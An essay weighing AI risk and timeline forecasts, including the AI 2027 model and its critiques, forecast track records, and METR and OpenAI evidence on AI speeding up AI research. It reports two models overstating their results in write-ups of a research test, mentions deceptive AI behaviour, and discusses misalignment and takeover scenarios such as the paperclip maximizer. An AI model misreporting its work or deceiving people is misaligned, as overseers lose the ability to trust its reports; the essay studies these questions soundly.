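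In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended putting probabilities on unprecedented events and argued that numbers make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. That is true of forecasts for the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider useful, but no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

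A stronger reason to use numbers is that a decision implies a probability anyway. A minister who accepts the other figures in the example but turns down the harmless policy is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 percent. Writing that estimate down doesn't make it better founded, but it lets other people challenge it.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and misalignment

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2 percent reflected imprecise measurements of a course that was already set, and further measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, more observation probably won't settle whether one will happen, because that depends on events that haven't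 happened yet.

Under one definition, a risk is speculative if it may turn out to be zero and research could settle whether it is. An asteroid that might hit Earth fits this definition, but nuclear war doesn't. Catastrophic misalignment also counts as speculative, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may be false.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips so literally that it takes over the world's resources. They doubt that anyone would give an AI so much power before it had proved itself in smaller jobs. They argue that if a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They acknowledge that some AI models have already behaved deceptively, but regard deception as an engineering problem developers can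 work on.

The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction between speculative risks and other risks. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The team adds that someone with complete foreknowledge would give a nuclear or AI catastrophe a chance of 0 or 100 percent, and that everyone else lacks facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will pursue goals of their own. It accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but only by degree.

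The distinction concerns whether research could show that a risk is zero. Forecasters can disagree widely about either kind of risk, so the nuclear figures don't refute the distinction. The point about missing facts is stronger, because a risk can depend both on things researchers could discover now and on choices nobody has made yet. Misalignment depends on both. Researchers can test whether a training method tends to produce deceptive AI, but they can't yet find out whether a company under pressure will release a suspect model in 2029. Research might therefore greatly lower the estimate without ever bringing it to zero.

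The AI Futures Project also reads Narayanan and Kapoor as telling policymakers not to focus on speculative risks. The asteroid is an odd example for that purpose, since astronomers responded to a 2 percent risk by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks and to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself.

The break-even example can show roughly what such research is worth. Bates warns that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the true risk is 0.1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 4 percent. The average risk is 1.66 percent, so adopting the harmless policy today gains 3.3 units on average. If researchers could first find out which figure was right, the government would adopt the policy only in the dangerous case, and the average gain would rise to 6 units.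 The research would therefore be worth up to 2.7 units, provided the disaster didn't happen before the results were in.

### Waiting for certainty about COVID-19

The AI Futures Project thinks planners may not have much time, and cites as evidence the dispute over the coronavirus that Tyler Cowen described in March 2020. One side doubted the worst outcomes "even if they cannot exactly say why". Cowen didn't know which side was wiser, though he was becoming more worried.

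Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the team's essay, has collected examples of people claiming there was "no evidence" that the coronavirus could cause a pandemic. These people pointed out that a pandemic required unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily abroad as it had in China. The team thinks the conditions for a pandemic were already visible, because the virus was virulent, had spread too far to contain, and was loose in a closely connected world. It accuses its critics of assuming that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain of being safe.

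The comparison does show that a lack of proof of danger isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting can do harm. If cases double every three days, a month's delay lets them grow about a thousandfold. Someone who calls a danger too speculative to act on should be able to explain how much harm waiting would do if the danger were real.

The comparison with COVID-19 doesn't prove that forecasts about AI deserve as much trust as forecasts about the virus did. In March 2020, forecasters had earlier pandemics to compare with, a good understanding of how the disease spread, and daily case counts. The AI Futures Project anticipates the objection about earlier pandemics and replies that people at the time didn't treat COVID-19 as a familiar risk. That shows people can ignore relevant precedents, but it doesn't give forecasters any for AI.

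COVID-19 is also a single case in which the alarm was right. The team mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm, and says it is only asking people to use the best tools they have for deciding under uncertainty. But false alarms can do harm, which should be counted in h. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and a few hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disease.

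So the comparison best supports early measures that do little harm if the alarm is false. A government that ordered extra masks in February 2020 risked a surplus, and testing AI models for dangerous abilities carries a similarly small risk. Halting AI research for years would do more harm if the alarm proved false, so anyone proposing it needs evidence about AI itself.

### What a formal model added

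A forecaster without a reference class can at least replace a hunch with a model that others can inspect. The AI Futures Project did this to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder, the event that sets off the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

The simpler version of the model starts from METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. In early 2025 that length was 15 minutes. The forecasters chose the length of task that a superhuman coder would have to manage, then extended the trend to find the date when it would reach that length. They gave roughly equal weight to two main curves. In one, the length doubles every 4.5 months. The other starts at the same rate, but each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They then moved the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

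In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took the model apart. titotal is a computational physicist who blogs under that name, and had four main complaints:

- **The accelerating curve always reaches infinity.** The doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, which adds up to 45 months. Someone could start with tasks of a nanosecond, require tasks of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.
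- **The model gave poor results for the past.** Run backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the speed-up from AI tools at between 3 and 30 percent.
- **The code left out a calculation that seemed central.** The write-up of the more elaborate version fitted a curve to AI scores on a test of research engineering. The simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead.
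- **The data fitted almost any story.** With only 11 data points, titotal drew six curves that arguably matched them. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

titotal advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they were wrong.

The AI Futures Project replied in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that many different curves fit the data. It attributed the model's poor results for the past largely to a bug. Halfway through a typical run, the code had AI speeding up research by a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median date by nine months. After all the corrections, including some from another critic, the median moved from August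 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

That is a large correction, but whether it matters depends on the decision. It would remove the case for a plan that made sense only if a superhuman coder was more likely than not by the end of 2027, but not for a plan that is worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent.

The team defended the accelerating curve by arguing that if an AI can do every task people can do, however long, then the length of task it can handle has no limit, so the curve has to shoot up at some point. The team also said that anyone who starts the curve at a nanosecond should start with slower doublings, because the team expects doublings to get easier as AI improves.

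This makes the curve less absurd, but it leaves the rate of acceleration to judgement. When Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated how much easier the doublings become, his answers implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last over one range of task lengths and 30 percent less over another. If applied to the whole of the original curve, the first rate would make it reach infinity in 64 months and the second in 15. *AI 2027*'s critics and defenders also disagree about how closely a model has to match past data, and *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to this disagreement.

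Lifland hadn't fully trusted the model. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028, because he suspected it contained mistakes he hadn't found. In a mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. This suggests that his judgement improved on the model, but neither date has arrived and Lifland is assessing his own forecast. The model still had a clear advantage over a hunch, because titotal could examine it and find a bug.

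The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. By the middle of the year the team had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to the original method's. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored what they already believed.

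### Acting on a flawed forecast

The AI Futures Project argues that people who don't model the future rely on "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. She would be planning as if AGI were far away if she ignored it because it is speculative, and as if it might be close if she avoided every expensive commitment because the future is uncertain.

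He makes a similar point about titotal's advice. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years, which implies a 0.5 percent chance that it arrives in the next five. It could also mean giving some weight to the researchers and executives at AI companies, many of whom expect it soon. The two readings lead to very different plans, so planners who want a robust strategy still have to decide which futures to take seriously.

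Other defenders of the forecast doubt that robust plans always exist. Someone who wants to shape AI law should get into government now if they expect AGI within a few years, but might do better to spend the first ten years becoming an expert if they expect it in thirty. A compromise between the two plans could fail in both cases.

That is a real difficulty for one person with one career, but much less of one for a government, which can assign some staff to urgent rules and train others for the long term. Planners also have methods for choosing between policies without agreed odds. A flawed forecast is most useful as a reason to add an early date to the cases they prepare for, and a poor reason to drop the later ones.

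### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected-value reasoning can also go wrong when a huge payoff outweighs a tiny probability. Philosophers call one version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for £10 and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune made by magic. The victim puts the chance that he will deliver at one in a trillion. The stranger then promises £100 trillion, which makes the offer worth £100 on average. Whenever the victim lowers the odds, the stranger can raise the prize, so under expected-value reasoning the victim should always pay.

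The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in counting extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live. Suppose that is 10 million billion people, and a policy that halves the risk of extinction does harm equivalent to the loss of 1,000 lives. The policy's expected benefit then exceeds its harm if the chance of extinction is above one in five trillion. Nobody can tell such a small chance from zero, or rule out an equally small chance that the policy itself causes extinction.

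None of this applies to an estimate of several percent. The argument then doesn't need to count future generations, since a 3 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 240 million deaths on average. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent amounts to about 30 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 percent risk would have drastic implications if governments took it at face value, which is why they attack the estimate. Dismissing the worry about AI as a Pascal's mugging assumes that the chance is tiny, which is the point in dispute.

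People who think the risk is tiny have to allow for being wrong. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is mistaken and the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times higher than the calculated figure. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the 1 percent is another guess, because no model can estimate the chance of its own failure. That is true, but any confidence that the calculation is right is also a guess.

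Tiny numbers can also re-enter the calculation through r, the share of the risk that a policy removes. A campaigner might claim that a £100 donation removes one trillionth of a 3 percent risk of extinction. Counting only people alive today, the donation saves about 0.0002 lives. Counting 10 million billion future people, it saves 300, which would make it one of the best purchases in history, even though nobody can measure a reduction of one trillionth. A planner can catch arguments like this by counting only the people now alive and checking whether the policy is still worth its cost.

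## How accurate radical and cautious forecasts have been

Since the 1950s, people have made forecasts about AI that can be scored, unlike forecasts of human extinction. For decades the bold ones did badly. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sixty-one years later they still can't, though they can do more and more of it.

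### Sixty years of early dates

Simon's dates were typical. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reduced each to a single date. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates varied widely, and Armstrong and Sotala couldn't tell them apart from the non-experts' dates or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

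Many of the 95 dates were still in the future in 2012, so the study mostly tested whether experts agree. Disagreement is still evidence about accuracy, because if one expert says 2020 and another says 2060, at least one of them is wrong by decades.

Ray Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions to grade in bulk, but the results depend heavily on who grades them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86 percent, as right or nearly right. Armstrong then had volunteers rate 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, and they rated just over 40 percent true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half outright false.

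Some of those failed forecasts were more early than wrong. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would use computers mostly by talking and gesturing, and learn mostly from simulated teachers. Neither was true then, but both are much closer to true now. An education ministry that had used his book to widen its planning would have lost little from the delay, but one that had relied on it to close its teacher-training colleges in 2015 would have regretted it.

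Even when grading is strict, a forecaster's success rate depends on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count, or 57 percent if partial hits get half credit. Neither figure means much without knowing how hard the questions were, since a forecaster could score 100 percent by making only safe predictions, such as that next year's chips will be faster.

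### "What 2026 Looks Like" and *AI 2027*

The best-known success among radical forecasts is Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed its date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander was helping Kokotajlo with the sequel at the time, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Like Clarke's examples, this one was also picked out in hindsight, since plenty of people wrote forecasts in 2021 and hardly anybody rereads the bad ones.

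*AI 2027* is a better test because it was already famous before anyone could check its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the pace of change in each measurable quantity with the pace in the scenario. A score of 1 means the two matched, and 0.5 means actual progress was half as fast. The paper put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

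That figure depends partly on how the team averaged the 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The team averaged by category instead, which gave a lower figure, because it thought computing power was a poor guide to what AI can do. The length of coding task that AI can finish grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

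The individual results were uneven:

- On a test of fixing real software bugs, the team had expected scores to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best was 74.5, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had a company there by June.
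- The scenario's leading company was 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project put the real lead among top American companies at 0 to 2 months.

Most of the descriptive passages held up too, but the team admits that some of them described what was already true in April 2025.

The takeoff in *AI 2027* runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At the graded pace, 65 percent of the scenario's, those figures become 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

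As events caught up, the team raised its estimate of the pace to about 75 percent in July. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he left a 10 percent chance that such an AI would arrive after October 2070.

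Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the team's forecasters expected a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

In 2025 this team moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence comes in, but a date that shifts by two years within nine months is a poor basis for a law. Lifland's August range of mid-2027 to 2070 was a better guide for planners than his median because it showed how uncertain he was.

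Another radical forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, has a mixed record so far. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. Of eight major predictions in the essay, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open models would fade, matters for policy because Aschenbrenner's advice on keeping ahead of China depended partly on a few companies holding the best AI.

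### The tournament, three years later

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more cautious than experts in predicting disaster, both from AI and from all causes combined. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1 percent, compared with the experts' 6 percent. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the medians were 9 and 20 percent.

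The tournament also included short-range questions, and the institute scored those due by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

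The institute found no relationship between how accurate individuals were in the short run and how much extinction risk they saw. The experts, who were the more worried group, gave almost four times as much probability as the other group to what happened on the Olympiad question, but this does not show that they are right about the danger. A forecaster can correctly predict that AI will do hard mathematics and still overestimate or underestimate the risk that people will lose control of it.

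### Who was most wrong about 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, made the broadest recent comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have done pretty well if they had assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

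| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
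| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The median estimate was about thirty years. Less than two years later, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result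 a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the wave of mathematical results. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Many of these misses aren't independent, though, because they come from getting the same question wrong. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, and he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued, so everyone who had hedged this way was too low on test after test.

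He also found that people who see a test score rise from 2 to 4 percent tend to expect 6 next, an error that planners could avoid. On many tests, progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. At the same rate, the score after 4 percent would be 8.

Some forecasts were too high. A survey at the start of 2025 tracked something akin to an "AI 2027 worldview", according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents expected AI to score 88 percent on the bug-fixing test by the end of the year, but it scored 81. Their forecast for AI companies' revenue, however, was too low by about half. Todd's revenue forecast may be too high, since his median for all the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

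The result about company leaders counts against critics' advice to discount forecasts from anyone who profits by them. The leaders had a motive to exaggerate, but they had also seen models that the public hadn't, and over these 18 months that knowledge seems to have affected their accuracy more than the motive did. But the period was short and progress happened to be fast. The leaders' forecasts would have been much less accurate if the older trend had returned.

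### Ahead on tests, ordinary in the economy

On the economy, by contrast, Todd and most other forecasters had expected AI to have no large effect on employment or national output by now, and there has been none. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

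Narayanan and Kapoor have a good claim to have been right about the economy so far. They expected AI's effects to depend on how quickly organisations change the way they work, and higher test scores don't bring about that change by themselves. Even heavy use of AI might not be visible in productivity statistics. If AI helps with 5.7 percent of work and cuts the time for that work by a third, output per hour rises by roughly 2 percent. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons.

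Revenue is the exception. It also exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

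Some of that acceleration comes from adding the two companies' revenues together. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company has 80 percent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 20 percent and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. The revenue is also still small relative to the economy, since a hundred billion dollars is about a third of one percent of what the United States produces in a year.

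The calm economy is consistent with a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, AI has disrupted the job market for junior programmers and raised share prices by late 2026, but there is no mass unemployment, and the drastic changes come after AI has taken over AI research. A planner who expects gradual change and one who expects a takeoff in 2027 would both have predicted about 4 percent unemployment for November 2026, so the figure doesn't favor either forecast.

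### A prediction about prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a directly testable forecast in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and that skilled people are already close to that limit.

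When they wrote that in 2025, AI was well behind. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, on a scale where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the AI team's scores:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
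| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. When Metaculus ranked people and systems individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

Other contests show similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held three of the top five places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, on 20 August. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that AI still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but his change of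 view is consistent with AI's improved scores.

The prediction still holds as worded, because matching people isn't meaningfully outperforming them, but it looks much less secure than it did in 2025. If chance sets the limit, the AI team's score should settle near zero. The last two seasons fit that, but they also fit a system that is still improving and is now overtaking people. A few more seasons should show which explanation is right.

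Planners will care more about conditional questions, such as how a party's election victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash, but these contests mostly leave them out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them first among the problems that remain for AI forecasters. A minister deciding on an AI law needs an answer to a conditional question, and a good score on predicting who will win elections doesn't show that an AI or human forecaster can give one.

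### Thorstad's doubts about takeoff

Many forecasts of AI test scores can now be checked against results, but hardly any forecasts of takeoff can, and the most radical forecasts depend on takeoff. In the published version of his paper, Thorstad argues that the case for takeoff rests on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and asks why it should then quickly exceed that level by several orders of magnitude.

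His target is a sustained period of accelerating growth, and he emphasizes "sustained". In 1960 a well-known model of world population extrapolated past growth to an infinite population in 2026. Growth had been speeding up for a long time, and the model fitted the past well. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Besides the bottlenecks and the growing scarcity of good ideas, he points to physical limits and the weak link between computing power and performance. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more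 intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he thinks few readers will believe.

Whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially, and METR has since supplied one, the length of task that AI can finish. But companies have also been spending exponentially more on AI, so the measure doesn't show that intelligence can grow this way on its own.

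Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the positive arguments for takeoff. Chalmers claims that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat cleverer than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship holds through many rounds of improvement. Turing's talent for design was also distinct from his intelligence, since many people as clever as he was could never have done what he did.

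Bostrom defines the speed of an AI's improvement as the effort put into improving it, weighted for quality, divided by the difficulty of each further improvement. He expects effort to rise sharply and difficulty to stay low. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's examples, such as training an AI on a whole library instead of a small database, but answers that each describes a quick early gain, while an intelligence explosion requires gains to continue.

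### AI doing AI research

Until recently, both sides of this argument had to work from analogies. In 2026 companies and outside researchers began to publish measurements.

OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often its agents completed research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. One would expect this unevenness from Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If AI instantly did 46 percent of a researcher's work and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.85 times as fast. If AI did 25 percent, it would go 1.33 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results.

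METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence yet that AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal test scores, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

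That last finding bears directly on Thorstad's argument, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. The speed-up estimate is also imprecise. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the estimated speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers.

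Another possible explanation for the speed-up is that the same jump in progress reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises this possibility in *nostalgebraist’s Shortform*, a running thread, in an entry added after METR's report. If AI were now accelerating its own progress, the field's leading edge should have sped up twice, but it has sped up only once.

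This is a serious objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. One reason to take METR's figure of 80 percent seriously is that METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist hadn't, but METR called the figure tentative.

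A second set of data came from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to answer questions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

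*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for the steep trend that fits the same dates without crediting AI researchers. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. If so, the trend is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten.

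Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't account for the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Broader indices of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that measurement is getting harder in general.

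The best evidence on the sceptical side comes from a test of whether AI models can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to devise one as good as a method that people had recently found and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

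One task can't settle much, and models have improved quickly on almost everything else that people have tested. But unlike the other figures, this result distinguishes between AI speeding up people's research and research continuing to accelerate without people. AI can do a good deal of the first by writing code and monitoring experiments while people supply the ideas, but the second requires AI to supply the ideas too.

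### From capabilities to takeoff

The people who foresaw the recent rise in AI capabilities have earned serious consideration for their forecasts of when AI will be able to do particular jobs, including the jobs that make up AI research. Their record is less of a reason to trust their forecasts of takeoff, partly because early progress looks almost the same whether or not a takeoff follows.

The AI Futures Project's first model includes a steady curve and an accelerating one, both starting with a doubling in 4.5 months. The third doubling comes after 13.5 months on the steady curve and 12.2 on the accelerating one, and a few odd measurements could hide that difference of about six weeks. The tenth comes after 45 months on the steady curve and 29 on the accelerating one. A forecaster who has been right about three doublings may have been using either curve, although only the accelerating one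 ends in a takeoff.

The team's own experience supports this. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4 percent chance. Despite having one of the best records on forecasting capabilities, they made a mistake whether METR or nostalgebraist is right. If METR is right, they were too cautious and were badly surprised by the first measured sign of takeoff. If nostalgebraist is right, they have since overreacted to something other than takeoff.

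The cautious forecasters' failures weaken some cautious claims more than others. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold deserve somewhat less trust on how soon AI will do a researcher's job. But Thorstad's argument is consistent with every result in Todd's table, because it concerns what happens once AI gets close to human ability.

A speed-up that keeps growing would count against Thorstad. If AI makes progress 1.7 times faster and the rate stays there, ten years of progress would take just under six, which is a large change but not a takeoff. METR has estimated the speed-up only once, for one company in a single autumn. A second estimate of about 1.7 in late 2027 would favour Thorstad, while an estimate of 4 or 5 would be the first direct evidence that AI progress accelerates itself.

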